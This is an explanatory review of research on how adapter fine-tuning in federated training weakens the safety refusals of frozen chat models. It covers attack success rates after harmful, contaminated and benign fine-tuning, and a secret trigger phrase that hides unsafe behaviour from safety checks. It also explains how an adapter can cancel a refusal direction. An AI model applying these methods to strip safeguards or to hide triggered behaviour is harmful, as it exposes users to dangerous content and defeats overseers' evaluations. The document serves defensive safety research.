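# How small adapter updates change the safety behaviour of a frozen language model in federated fine-tuning

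## Adapters, frozen models and federated training

Federated fine-tuning lets several organisations or devices adapt one language model together while each keeps its own training data. A hospital may be unable to send patient notes to another hospital, but it can train a copy of a shared model on those notes and share only the parameters that changed. With large language models, the participants usually freeze the pretrained model (the backbone) and train a small add-on, an adapter, which is often less than one per cent of the model's size. A coordinating server combines the adapters and sends the result back to each participant.

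The backbone is usually a chat model that its developer has already trained to refuse dangerous requests. Experiments show that an adapter can weaken or remove this behaviour even when the backbone's weights are frozen.

### How a chat model learns to refuse

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. It transforms its input using numbers called weights, often billions of them. Pretraining sets these weights using a very large body of text, and the resulting model continues a harmful passage about as readily as a harmless one. Developers change this in post-training. One step is instruction tuning, which trains the model on pairs of instructions and responses. *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (Ye, Chai and colleagues, 2024) describes the safety portion of such data as harmful instructions paired with harmless responses.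 Many developers add reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare or rate the model's answers and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. In a variant, another AI model provides the ratings.

Safety behaviour, the outcome of interest here, is a model's trained tendency to refuse harmful requests or answer them safely. It can be quite reliable when harmful requests are stated plainly. In *PEFT-as-an-Attack! Jailbreaking Language Models during Federated Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Li, Ngai and colleagues (2024) tested four openly available chat models before any further training, and each gave harmful answers to fewer than 4% of the harmful requests.

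Post-training creates safety behaviour by adjusting the same weights that produce grammar and arithmetic, so no separate component of the model holds it. The model computes a refusal through the same matrix multiplications as any other response, and anything that alters those multiplications can alter its refusals. A company that runs a model on its own servers can also place filters around it, but an organisation that downloads the weights gets only the safety behaviour they encode.

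### Three kinds of adapter

Most current language models are transformers, which are built from stacked blocks. Each block has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. Most of the computation in both parts is multiplication by large weight matrices, and normalisation layers keep the signals at a steady size. Full fine-tuning updates all of the model's weights. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) trains a small set of parameters and keeps the rest frozen.

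The most widely used PEFT method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, started from the hypothesis that adapting a model to a new task requires only a simple change to each weight matrix. They keep a pretrained matrix W₀, with d rows and k columns, fixed and add the product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + BA

Here B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is much smaller than d or k. A compresses an input x to r numbers, B expands those to d numbers, and the model adds the result to W₀x. Training starts with random values in A and zeros in B, so BA is zero and the model at first behaves exactly as before. Hu and colleagues also multiply BA by a constant, α/r, which avoids most of the retuning when they change the rank. The matrix W contains the effective weights, which are the ones the model actually computes with.

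A square matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16,777,216 entries. At rank 8, the adapter's two thin matrices together have 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 entries, or 0.39% as many. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the general count as the rank r multiplied by the sum of the input and output dimensions, and uses 4,096 and 8 as its example values.

Training an adapter means finding fewer numbers, but the product BA is still a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and can shift all 16.8 million effective weights. The low rank restricts the pattern of the shift, so the adapter can respond to at most eight independent directions in the input and change the output along at most eight. After training, an operator can compute W₀ + BA and store the sum as an ordinary matrix. Hu and colleagues point out that the merged model runs as fast as the original, and that subtracting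 BA recovers W₀.

A second method multiplies where LoRA adds. *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* (2022) introduced it under the name (IA)³, for "Infused Adapter by Inhibiting and Amplifying Inner Activations". Attention computes a set of keys K and a set of values V from the text, and the feed-forward part computes an intermediate signal h. In every block, (IA)³ replaces

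K with s₁ ⊙ K, V with s₂ ⊙ V, and h with s₃ ⊙ h

where s₁, s₂ and s₃ are trained vectors and ⊙ means that each component of the signal has its own multiplier. All multipliers start at one, which again leaves the model unchanged at first. A factor above one amplifies a component and a factor near zero silences it. This adapter, too, can disappear into the weights, because s ⊙ (Wx) equals (s ⊙ W)x: scaling the output of a matrix is the same as scaling its rows.

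Normalisation tuning adds nothing to the model and retrains a part that is already there. Many current models use a form of normalisation that Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed as a cheaper alternative to the earlier standard. For an input x with n components it computes

Norm(x) = g ⊙ x / √((x₁² + … + xₙ²)/n)

The division brings the input to a standard size, and the learned vector g then rescales each component. Tuning changes only g, which is a small part of the original model, and leaves all the large matrices fixed.

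Zhao, Tu and colleagues (2023), in *Tuning LayerNorm in Attention*, applied the idea to language models being trained to handle images. They report that training only the normalisation weights, 0.004% of the parameters at the 7-billion scale, gave an average gain of 4.3% over LoRA on five benchmarks. Individual results varied widely. On one test of visual perception, the version built on Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model scored 372 with normalisation tuning and 710 with LoRA, but normalisation tuning scored higher in the 13-billion version.

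Li and colleagues used all three methods in a federated setting and counted the trained parameters for the same 7-billion Llama 2 chat model:

| Adapter | What training changes | Trained numbers | Share of all parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | Matrices B and A, added to frozen matrices | 40.0 million | 0.59% |
| (IA)³ | Vectors that rescale keys, values and feed-forward signals | 0.6 million | 0.009% |
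| Normalisation tuning | The vector g in each normalisation layer | 0.3 million | 0.004% |

In Li and colleagues' experiments on medical examination questions, LoRA improved accuracy for all four models. The two smaller adapters gave mixed results and sometimes left the model worse than before. Li and colleagues acknowledge that LoRA's advantage may come partly from training more parameters.

### One round of federated training

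Federated learning is older than the fine-tuning of large language models. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google devised it in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016) to train models on phone data, such as photos and typed messages, that was useful but too private to collect. Their clients trained and returned entire networks, which were small by present standards. When clients train adapters instead, the procedure is the same, but they send back much less data than they would for the full model.

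Suppose that every client already has a copy of the backbone. At the start of round t the server selects some or all of the clients and sends them the current adapter parameters, θₜ. Each selected client trains the adapter on its own data for a number of steps, with the backbone frozen, and arrives at slightly different values. Client k subtracts the values it received from the values it reached and uploads the difference, Δθₖ, its adapter update. The server then combines the updates by federated averaging, or FedAvg:

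θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + Σₖ (nₖ/n) Δθₖ

In this formula, nₖ is the number of training examples at client k, and n is the total across the clients in that round. Three clients with 1,000, 3,000 and 6,000 examples have weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. If training at the first client raises an adapter parameter by 0.02, training at the second lowers it by 0.01 and training at the third leaves it unchanged, the shared value changes by 0.002 − 0.003 = −0.001. The server then sends out the new adapter, and the next round begins.

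McMahan and colleagues tested whether averaging separately trained networks works, using pairs of small networks that recognise handwritten digits, each trained on its own 600 examples. Averaging gave a bad model when the two networks had started from different random values, but when they had started from the same values, the average had a lower error on the full dataset than either network alone. The broadcast at the start of each round supplies this common starting point.

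LoRA complicates the averaging, because multiplying the average B matrix by the average A matrix does not generally give the average of the products BA. *What Should Federated LoRA Share?* (Du, He and Feng, 2026) compares several ways of handling this. Some designs average both matrices anyway. Others fix A at a common value and share only B, share A and let each client keep a private B, or combine the full products. The paper also proposes a method in which clients share neither matrix and instead send the server a compact summary of the directions in which their adapters act most strongly.

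The number of clients and rounds also varies. Li and colleagues used 15 clients, all active in every round, with 50 training steps per round and 25 rounds by default. Ye and colleagues used 10 clients with 500 examples each and selected three clients per round, for 100 rounds of 10 steps. Both teams simulated their clients on research computers, which is normal practice in this field.

Adapters suit this arrangement chiefly because they are quick to send. McMahan and colleagues regarded communication as the main bottleneck in federated learning and assumed that a phone could upload at most about one megabyte per second. At two bytes per parameter, the full 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model takes up about 13.4 gigabytes. Uploading it at that speed would take nearly four hours, compared with 80 seconds for the LoRA adapter in the table. Each client has to repeat the upload in every round it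 joins.

Memory is the other practical constraint. Adam, a common training algorithm, stores two running averages for each parameter it trains but none for frozen parameters. When Hu and colleagues fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, LoRA reduced memory use from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. At rank 4, with adapters on two of the attention matrices in each block, the saved file shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

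Federated training keeps raw data on the client, which protects privacy, but not completely. McMahan and colleagues argue that an update will generally contain much less information than the data behind it, but they note that in a simple model based on word counts, the update can show exactly which words a user typed. Keeping the data on the client is also a drawback for safety, because the server averages updates without seeing the examples that produced them.

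### Systems built so far

The clearest examples of adapter-based federation with language models come from medicine. The system in *Flow of Knowledge* (2025) freezes the backbone, trains LoRA adapters at each site and sends only the adapters for aggregation. Its developers tested it on medical datasets that differ sharply between clients, including in language. *Toward Federated Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026), a case study approved by Yale's research ethics board, likewise freezes the original matrices and trains only the LoRA matrices B and A. Both are research systems. *Flow of Knowledge* describes its system as practically ready for use across institutions, but this claim is about the software and is not evidence that hospitals rely on it.

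Three United States nuclear weapons laboratories have gone somewhat further towards deployment. According to Sandia Lab News, Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore spent a year building a federated model as a pilot project and now have a prototype. insideHPC's *3 National Security Labs, 1 Federated Learning AI Model* (2025) calls the model Chandler. The motive is similar to that in medicine: the laboratories hold proprietary data that they cannot easily share, but the knowledge in it would be useful to all three. Carlson (2026), in *Federated LLM Training Across NNSA Labs*, lists Meta's Llama 3 models with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters as the starting points. The project is evidence that institutions will federate the training of large language models, but not that they will use adapters to do so.

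*A new operational standard for industrial federation*, by Apheris, the company that ran the project, describes how AbbVie, Johnson & Johnson, Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb and Takeda jointly fine-tuned OpenFold3, a model that predicts protein structures. Training ran for nearly a month on 80 high-end processors inside the companies' own computing environments. Each company returned updates of roughly two gigabytes, and the model was too large to combine after every batch. OpenFold3 does not hold conversations and has no refusal behaviour that fine-tuning could weaken, but the project shows that competitors will accept federated fine-tuning when the data is valuable enough.

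### How researchers score safety

To measure safety behaviour, researchers give a model a fixed list of harmful requests and classify its answers. Two common lists are AdvBench and JailbreakBench. BeaverTails contains questions with answers that human annotators have labelled safe or unsafe. It was intended for safety research, but Li and colleagues and Ye and colleagues both use its unsafe answers as training data to simulate clients who want to damage the shared model.

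The usual summary figure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that receive an answer judged harmful. If 30 of 200 harmful requests receive such an answer, the ASR is 15%. Some researchers report the complement, a safety rate, where higher is better. Both figures depend on who or what judges the answers.

String matching needs the least computation. A program searches each answer for stock refusal phrases, such as "I cannot help with that", and counts the answer as safe if it contains one. A judge model is a language model that classifies the request and answer as a pair. Li and colleagues use one of OpenAI's models for this and caution that its classifications are approximate. A reward model estimates, on a continuous scale, how favourably a person would rate the answer. Its scores are useful for comparing two models, but the scale has no natural point at which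 an answer becomes unsafe.

Different methods of scoring safety can rank the same two models in opposite orders. Ye and colleagues tested models on AdvBench using string matching, a judge model and a reward model. A model trained only by well-behaved clients had a safety rate of 82.9% by string matching and 66.2% by the judge model. A second model had been attacked and then repaired, with the server training it further on safe answers from another language model. It scored 77.3% by string matching and 84.2% by the judge model. The repaired model was therefore less safe than the unattacked one by string matching, but safer according to both the judge model and the reward model.

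String matching identifies refusals by their stock phrases. It therefore marks an answer as unsafe if it steers the user towards something harmless without using one, and as safe if it apologises and then supplies the dangerous content. A change in score after a repair may only mean that the model has learned to decline in different words. Judge models err differently because each has its own threshold for vague or half-useful answers. A reward model trained on human ratings may also reward fluency and penalise a safe but clumsy refusal.

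The judge's 66.2% for Ye and colleagues' unattacked model corresponds to an ASR of about 34%, whereas Li and colleagues found at most 4% in their chat models before fine-tuning. But Ye and colleagues started from the pretrained version of Llama 2, without Meta's chat training, and used a different judge, so the gap does not show that federated training alone raised the rate of harmful answers eightfold.

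## Evidence from fine-tuning by a single party

A federated client does ordinary fine-tuning on its own data after it receives an adapter and before it sends back an update. Single-party fine-tuning experiments therefore show how a client can change safety behaviour before the server averages the updates. They are also easier to interpret, because no other client's update can mask or cancel the effect.

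The effect on safety depends heavily on the training data. Harmful fine-tuning uses only examples that work against safety training, typically dangerous requests followed by compliant answers. Contaminated fine-tuning uses ordinary data with some harmful examples mixed in, as can happen when a company trains on customer conversations it has not fully checked. Benign fine-tuning uses only ordinary data, so any loss of safety is unintended.

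### The 2023 experiments

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested harmful and benign fine-tuning on the same two chat models. Meta had published the weights of the first, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. OpenAI's customers could fine-tune the second, GPT-3.5 Turbo, through a paid service without seeing its weights.

To measure safety, the team wrote 330 harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The team reported the share of answers that scored 5, which is an ASR with a strict threshold. It also compared GPT-4's scores with human ratings on 400 answers. When it reduced the scores to harmful or not harmful, agreement was 0.79 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

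Qi and colleagues fine-tuned models on 10, 50 or 100 harmful examples, none of which overlapped with the test requests. Ten examples raised the ASR of GPT-3.5 Turbo from 1.8% to 88.8%, and 100 raised it to 91.8%. OpenAI charged less than $0.20 for the ten-example job. For Llama 2, the ASR rose from 0.3% to 50.0% with ten examples and to 80.0% with 100. The ten-example run on Llama 2 updated the weights only five times.

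Qi and colleagues wrote a different set of ten examples to remove safeguards without including any harmful request or answer. Fine-tuning on these examples trained the model to take on an obedient persona and raised the ASR to as much as 87.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 72.1% for Llama 2. This counts as harmful fine-tuning because of its purpose, but neither OpenAI's moderation tool nor the GPT-4 judge flagged any of the examples, and a person checking them for dangerous content would find none.

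In these experiments, the team trained all of Llama 2's weights. It then repeated three of the experiments with the backbone frozen, using LoRA, LLaMA-Adapter and prefix tuning. The last two methods train extra vectors that the attention layers use alongside the text. The table gives the ASR for each method.

| Training data | Before training | All weights | LoRA | LLaMA-Adapter | Prefix tuning |
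|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 0.3% | 80.0% | 80.6% | 67.6% | 42.4% |
| 10 persona examples | 0% | 72.1% | 67.3% | 13.9% | 0% |
| Alpaca (ordinary instructions) | 0.3% | 16.1% | 25.2% | 26.4% | 24.8% |

Fine-tuning on harmful data with LoRA damaged the model's safety as much as training every weight did. The other two methods did less damage, even though the team had searched for effective training settings for each.

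The last row shows the benign case, fine-tuning on Alpaca, a collection of about 52,000 general instructions with answers generated by an OpenAI model. Qi and colleagues first removed 1,902 examples related to safety, to represent a user who takes no precautions. All three PEFT methods appear to have been worse for safety than full fine-tuning, but most of this difference may come from the batch size. The team used the recommended settings for each method, which included 128 examples per update for full fine-tuning and 16 for the PEFT methods. When the team ran full fine-tuning with 16 examples per update, its ASR was 23.6%, close to LoRA's 25.2%.

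Fine-tuning on ordinary data also weakened GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety behaviour. Its attack success rate (ASR) rose from 5.5% to 31.8% after training on Alpaca, and from 4.5% to 23.9% after training on Dolly, a set of instructions and answers written by employees of the software company Databricks.

The size of the benign effect also depended on other choices. Full fine-tuning of Llama 2 on the same Alpaca data gave an ASR between 15.8% and 46.4%, depending on the learning rate (how far each update moves the weights) and the batch size. Switching the test to AdvBench, where the team used string matching, lowered the ASR of the Llama 2 model fine-tuned on Alpaca by a factor of three, to 5.2%. The models trained on harmful examples still scored 85.0% or more on that test.

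Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, tested whether fine-tuning could also cheaply undo the safety training of a much larger model. They combined LoRA with quantisation, which stores each frozen weight with fewer bits. At 8 bits per weight, the 70-billion-parameter model needs 70 to 80 gigabytes of memory, about half what it needs at the usual 16. They trained on synthetic harmful instructions and responses, used one graphics processor and spent less than $200, including the cost of generating the data.

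After training, the 70-billion-parameter model refused 5 of the 520 requests in AdvBench. The team considered AdvBench too limited and wrote a second list of 783 questions. The original chat model refused 744 of them (95%) and the fine-tuned model refused 5 (0.6%). The loss of refusals also spread beyond the topics in the training data. With 103 further questions included about copyright, a subject absent from that data, the fine-tuned model's refusal rate was 1.9%, which means it refused only about a dozen of the copyright questions.

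The model's general ability did not decline. Its score on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, went from 0.62 to 0.63, and its score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, went from 0.82 to 0.83. These scores matter because a model so damaged that it produced nonsense would also have a refusal rate of zero, but it would be useless to anyone seeking dangerous information.

Lermen and colleagues identified refusals by matching stock phrases and, for their own list of prompts, by having a human read the answers as well. Counting refusals doesn't show whether the answers were harmful or competent. Qi and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge whether answers fulfilled the request, and they found the same loss of safety in a smaller Llama 2 model. Together, the two experiments leave little doubt that harmful fine-tuning made Llama 2 less safe.

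### Harmful fine-tuning of newer models

Developers have changed how they train for safety since Llama 2, and some researchers have published versions of open models that they trained specifically to resist this kind of tampering. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent test of whether any of this has helped. It covers 21 models with up to 8 billion parameters, mainly from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Five are versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model with added defences.

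The team applied nine kinds of tampering to the models. Some trained all the weights and others trained a LoRA adapter, using either harmless or harmful data. One altered the model's internal signals without changing its weights. For each combination of model and attack, the team ran 40 trials with different training settings and kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge and reasoning test. Without this limit, some models received high harmfulness scores even though they had lost much of their ability.

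The measure was StrongREJECT, which scores each answer between 0 and 1 according to whether it complies and how specific and convincing it is. Each of the 21 models, including the five with added defences, scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. The most severe attack was usually jailbreak-tuning, which combines harmful fine-tuning with the kinds of prompt people use to get around refusals.

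These are worst cases over nine attacks, so 0.74 is not a typical result for a LoRA adapter trained on harmful examples. The search over 40 settings also represents a determined attacker, whereas a careless client with bad data would train once with default settings. But a defender has to assume that an attacker will search. Hossain and colleagues found no model whose refusals held under such a search, so the 2023 result was not specific to Llama 2.

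### Bad advice in one subject

In the harmful fine-tuning described so far, a model trained to answer some dangerous requests then answers others. Researchers have also trained models on bad answers to innocent questions. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trace this work to a 2025 experiment in which Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code. The model then behaved badly on questions unrelated to programming, an effect called emergent misalignment.

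According to Rao and colleagues, Turner and colleagues reproduced the effect later in 2025 with a single LoRA adapter of rank 1. For the 4,096 by 4,096 matrix in the earlier example, such an adapter would have 8,192 numbers and could shift the matrix's output along only one direction. The training sets included bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement of extreme sports.

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports how often three models, fine-tuned on the medical, financial and sports material respectively, gave misaligned answers to prompts outside their training subject. Each model answered 168 such prompts eight times, giving 1,344 answers. The misaligned share was 26.8% for the medical model, 34.5% for the financial model and 27.3% for the sports model. Most answers were acceptable, but someone who asked one of these models several questions unrelated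 to its training would probably receive a misaligned one.

Rao and colleagues repeated the experiment on the chat model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They froze the backbone and trained either a single rank-1 adapter or rank-32 adapters throughout the model on risky answers to questions about money. At regular intervals during training, they asked the model eight harmless questions 50 times each. A judge model scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence, and the researchers counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The rate of misaligned answers rose sharply at both ranks, reproducing the basic finding.

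Rao and colleagues next trained the misaligned model on safe financial advice, and its behaviour recovered within about 40 examples. When they returned to the risky advice, the model stayed aligned. However, the safe answers in their dataset were much longer than the risky ones, and once they made the lengths similar, the risky advice misaligned the recovered model again. The model's apparent immunity had been a product of answer length. They conclude that the evidence for emergent misalignment is less robust than earlier papers had claimed.

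They also tested the misaligned models on StrongREJECT and found no strong effect. Training on bad advice had made the model answer innocent questions harmfully but had left its responses to harmful requests largely unchanged. Emergent misalignment therefore differs from the loss of refusals that Hossain and colleagues measured with the same benchmark. Most of the research tests the shared model only with lists of harmful requests, and a federated system that does the same could miss the effect of a client whose data contains bad medical advice.

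### A small share of harmful examples

An organisation is much more likely to train accidentally on a large dataset with some harmful examples than on purely harmful data. Rao and colleagues note that in realistic training it is hard to guarantee that every toxic or adversarial example has been removed.

*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) provides the clearest recent measurement. A Llama chat model with 3 billion parameters refused 82% of harmful requests before fine-tuning and 95% after LoRA training on harmless data. When explicitly harmful questions and answers made up 5% of the training data, the attack success rate after LoRA training was 94% to 96% across the Llama model and a Qwen model.

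The refusal rates and ASRs in that comparison add up to 100%, so the ASR counts every answer that is not a refusal. Some of those answers may have been vague or useless, and a stricter judging method would probably give a lower figure. Even so, the two runs differed in one training example out of 20, and the same method strengthened the model's refusals in one run and nearly eliminated them in the other.

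The 2023 results make this less surprising. In a dataset of 2,000 examples, 5% is 100 examples, and Qi and colleagues measured an ASR of about 80% in Llama 2 after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples. The other 1,900 examples contain few dangerous requests, so training on them does little to preserve the model's refusals. If this explanation is right, the number of harmful examples matters more than their share, and a large, mostly clean dataset is less safe than that share suggests. Testing this would require varying the number and the share separately.

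Including refusals in the fine-tuning data can reduce the loss of safety. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on their 100 harmful examples together with 100 examples in which the assistant declines harmful requests. The attack success rate (ASR) was 23.0%, compared with 91.8% for the harmful examples alone. The model was still much less safe than the original, which had an ASR of 1.8%.

Mixing refusals into harmful training data can also hide its effect. In another test on GPT-3.5 Turbo, Qi and colleagues attached a secret phrase to the 100 harmful requests and again added 100 refusals without the phrase. The resulting model's ASR was 4.2% on requests without the phrase, low enough to pass many safety checks, and 63.3% on requests with it. OpenAI does not tell customers which parameters its service trains, so this result concerns fine-tuning in general, not adapters specifically.

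Filtering harmful examples out of the training data is an obvious precaution, but the tools available in 2023 did it poorly. Qi and colleagues ran three moderation tools on their 100 harmful answers. OpenAI's flagged 21%, Google's Perspective 17% and the open-source Detoxify 27%. GPT-4 flagged all 100 when given the usage policy and a scoring guide, so a better but more expensive filter was possible. In a federated system, each client would have to run the filter itself, because the server never sees the examples.

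Researchers have studied contamination less systematically than purely harmful training. Hossain and colleagues, for example, ran their jailbreak-tuning attacks on 100% harmful data, although the original versions of those attacks mixed a small amount of harmful data into harmless data. The striking result at 5% comes from only two models and doesn't show how ASR falls as the share drops to 1% or 0.1%, the range a company with reasonably careful data collection would want to know about.

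### Ordinary data

Later results on benign fine-tuning are mixed. *RefusalGuard* (2026) trained LoRA adapters for Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 chat model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Both models became substantially less safe, though the decline was smaller than after harmful fine-tuning. The problems contain nothing dangerous and are the kind of narrow, useful data that companies fine-tune models on.

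In *Skin-Deep*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which models benign fine-tuning would affect most, using a fragility score computed from each model's internal signals before any fine-tuning. They then trained rank-8 LoRA adapters on between 5 and 200 harmless examples from Alpaca and tested seven models from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Gemma and Tulu families on 50 harmful requests. Among the models that were safe at the start, the one with the lowest fragility score complied with harmful requests least often after training on 200 examples. This suggests that the same harmless data affects some models more than others. But the finding concerns one model at one dataset size, and three of the seven models had only one training run at each size.

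*Safety Offset Learning* (2026) found that ordinary Alpaca examples had almost no effect on safety. It trained LoRA adapters for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 chat model on 100 examples from a cleaned version of Alpaca, and the model's score on the paper's safety measure went from 1.01 to 1.00. It then rewrote the prompts to make the model increasingly likely to refuse them, but kept the harmless answers. Before training, the model refused 6% of the mildest rewrites and 88% of the strongest. Training on the rewrites the model tended to refuse did more damage to safety, apparently because each one trained it to answer a prompt it would otherwise have refused.

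If this is right, "benign" is too broad a category. Two datasets can look equally harmless to a human reader but differ in how many of their prompts resemble requests the model would refuse. A set of medical or legal questions might contain many such prompts, and a set of recipes very few.

Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025) conducted the largest study of benign PEFT, *Efficiency vs. Alignment*. They first examined nearly 50,000 adapters on Hugging Face, a public model repository, to find out which methods people use. About 48,000 were LoRA adapters and only 100 used (IA)³. They then chose four popular chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Mistral and Gemma.

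The researchers tested LoRA, (IA)³, Prompt-Tuning and P-Tuning on each model. The last two leave the model's internal computation unchanged and instead train a short sequence of artificial input vectors, which the model reads before the user's text. The researchers trained on about 20,800 examples from each of UltraChat and UltraFeedback, two widely used collections of harmless conversations. They varied the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and the training objective, and repeated every configuration three times.

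This produced 264 fine-tuned models. The team discarded 10 that failed to run and 19 that could no longer hold a reasonable conversation, which left 235. It tested safety with HEx-PHI, Qi and colleagues' benchmark of 330 requests. The classifier Llama Guard 2 labelled each answer safe or unsafe, and the safety score is the percentage of safe answers. Before fine-tuning, the score was 93.9 for Llama, 92.1 for Gemma, 83.9 for Qwen and 55.2 for Mistral, whose developers released it without specific safety training.

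Across all the fine-tuned models, the safety score fell by an average of 2.58 points, which was not statistically significant, but the results differed by method. The median change in safety was positive for LoRA and (IA)³, while the two prompt-based methods tended to reduce safety and varied more. (IA)³ did significantly better than both prompt-based methods, and LoRA did significantly better than P-Tuning.

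Taraghi and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 judge the answers that Llama Guard 2 had judged for one configuration, five passes over the UltraFeedback data at the lower learning rate. Llama Guard 2 had labelled as unsafe an average of 18.7% of the answers the four models gave before fine-tuning.

| Method | Average change in safety score | Unsafe answers, Llama Guard 2 | Unsafe answers, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
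| LoRA, rank 4 | +4.9 | 13.8% | 15.8% |
| (IA)³ | +1.0 | 17.8% | 21.1% |
| Prompt-Tuning | −6.3 | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| P-Tuning | −15.3 | 34.1% | 32.5% |

The figures for Prompt-Tuning do not match exactly because the first column excludes models that had lost their conversational ability, while the other two include them. The methods rank in the same order under both judges, so the pattern does not depend on one classifier.

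Raising the LoRA rank to 8 and 16 increased the average gain to 6.1 and 7.1 points, so a larger adapter did not make the model less safe in this setting. With P-Tuning, the model lost 15.3 points when it used 20 artificial vectors but gained more than 2 when it used 50 or 100. Taraghi and colleagues treat the advantage of LoRA and (IA)³ over prompt-based methods as a general pattern. Their figures support this for Prompt-Tuning at every length tested, but the choice of 20 vectors may explain much of P-Tuning's loss in the main experiments.

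Their claim that both LoRA and (IA)³ give statistically significant safety gains also needs a small correction. Compared with the original models, the gain for (IA)³ was significant, but the gain for LoRA just missed the usual threshold (p = 0.059). These results support the claim that LoRA did not generally reduce safety in these experiments, but they are weaker evidence that LoRA improves safety.

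The choice of model mattered as much as the fine-tuning method. Gemma was the only one of the four models with a significant average loss of safety, and it declined in all 11 categories of harm. Llama changed little. Mistral varied most, and LoRA and (IA)³ often made it safer. It also had the most room to improve, since almost half of its original answers were unsafe, and a model with little safety training can learn caution from conversations that show good behaviour. An average gain across the four models may therefore reflect improvement in a weak model more than preserved safety in a strong one.

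An average can also hide losses in particular subjects. Across the fine-tuned models, safety fell significantly for child abuse content, fraud, adult content and privacy violations, but rose significantly for malware. Qi and colleagues had found malware to be among the categories most damaged by benign fine-tuning, so the weak points also differed between the two sets of models and data.

Taraghi and colleagues also fine-tuned 96 more models on CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 programming instructions. This time overall safety fell significantly compared with the original models. But when they compared each run with a conversational run that used the same model, method and settings, overall safety did not differ significantly. The programming result is therefore better evidence that benign training can reduce safety than that code is especially risky.

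The contrast with the Alpaca result of Qi and colleagues probably has several causes. They removed safety-related examples, whereas UltraChat and UltraFeedback had been filtered for quality and helpfulness. Any polite refusals left in those conversations would help to maintain refusal behaviour. The models are also newer, and the judges differ. No experiment has tested these factors one at a time.

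### How well established each case is

The evidence that harmful fine-tuning weakens safety behaviour is strong enough to treat as settled for current open-weight models. It covers several model families, with sizes from a few billion to 70 billion parameters, and measures both how often models refused and whether their answers were judged useful. Training an adapter is sufficient to weaken safety behaviour, and ten examples can be enough. Emergent misalignment from bad advice occurs in the models tested, but its strength and persistence depend on details of the dataset.

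Fine-tuning on contaminated data is very likely to be dangerous when the data include dozens or more explicitly harmful examples. The mechanism is the same as in fine-tuning on harmful data alone, and in the one direct comparison with benign training, 5% contamination had a drastic effect. The evidence does not yet support a safe threshold, so a client cannot assume that a small percentage is harmless.

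Fine-tuning on benign data has raised the attack success rate (ASR) by tens of percentage points in some experiments, left it unchanged in others and lowered it in a few. The result depends on the starting model, the content of the data, the adapter method and the learning rate, so knowing that the data is harmless is not enough to predict it. An organisation that fine-tunes a model for a legitimate purpose has to test the safety of the fine-tuned model, because the original model's score may no longer apply.

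## What freezing the backbone does and does not preserve

In many of the experiments where fine-tuning weakened a model's refusals, the backbone's weights never changed. Those weights encode the developer's safety training, and adapter training does not alter them. But once an operator attaches an adapter, the model's behaviour depends on the effective weights, which include whatever the adapter adds. The adapted model can therefore be less safe than the original.

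An adapter can change what a layer computes without changing the layer's frozen weights. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by a frozen weight of 5 and an adapter adds −6. The stored weight is still 5, but the layer now multiplies by −1, so every output has the opposite sign.

In a full-sized layer, LoRA can cancel the response to one direction of the input. Let a be a unit column vector in that direction. A rank-one adapter with B = −W₀a and A = aᵀ gives the effective matrix W₀ − W₀aaᵀ. Multiplying this by a gives W₀a − W₀a = 0, so the layer no longer responds to a. Inputs at right angles to a produce the same output as before. If the model relied on direction a to recognise dangerous requests, that signal disappears at this layer even though W₀ is unchanged. Training is unlikely to arrive at exactly this adapter, but LoRA allows it.

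Adapters also change the output of later layers that have no adapter. Each of these frozen layers still computes the same function, but on a different input.

### Removing an adapter and merging it

Freezing leaves the backbone's stored weights unchanged, which an auditor can verify by comparing the backbone file with the developer's release. If the operator has kept the adapter as a separate file, unloading it restores the original model with its original refusals.

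Developers value separate adapters mainly for convenience. Hu and colleagues calculate that storing 100 adapted versions of GPT-3 would take about 354 gigabytes with one backbone and 100 LoRA adapters, but about 35 terabytes with 100 full models. *Tina* (2025), which used LoRA to improve the reasoning of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, notes that an operator can switch the reasoning behaviour on and off without keeping several copies of the model.

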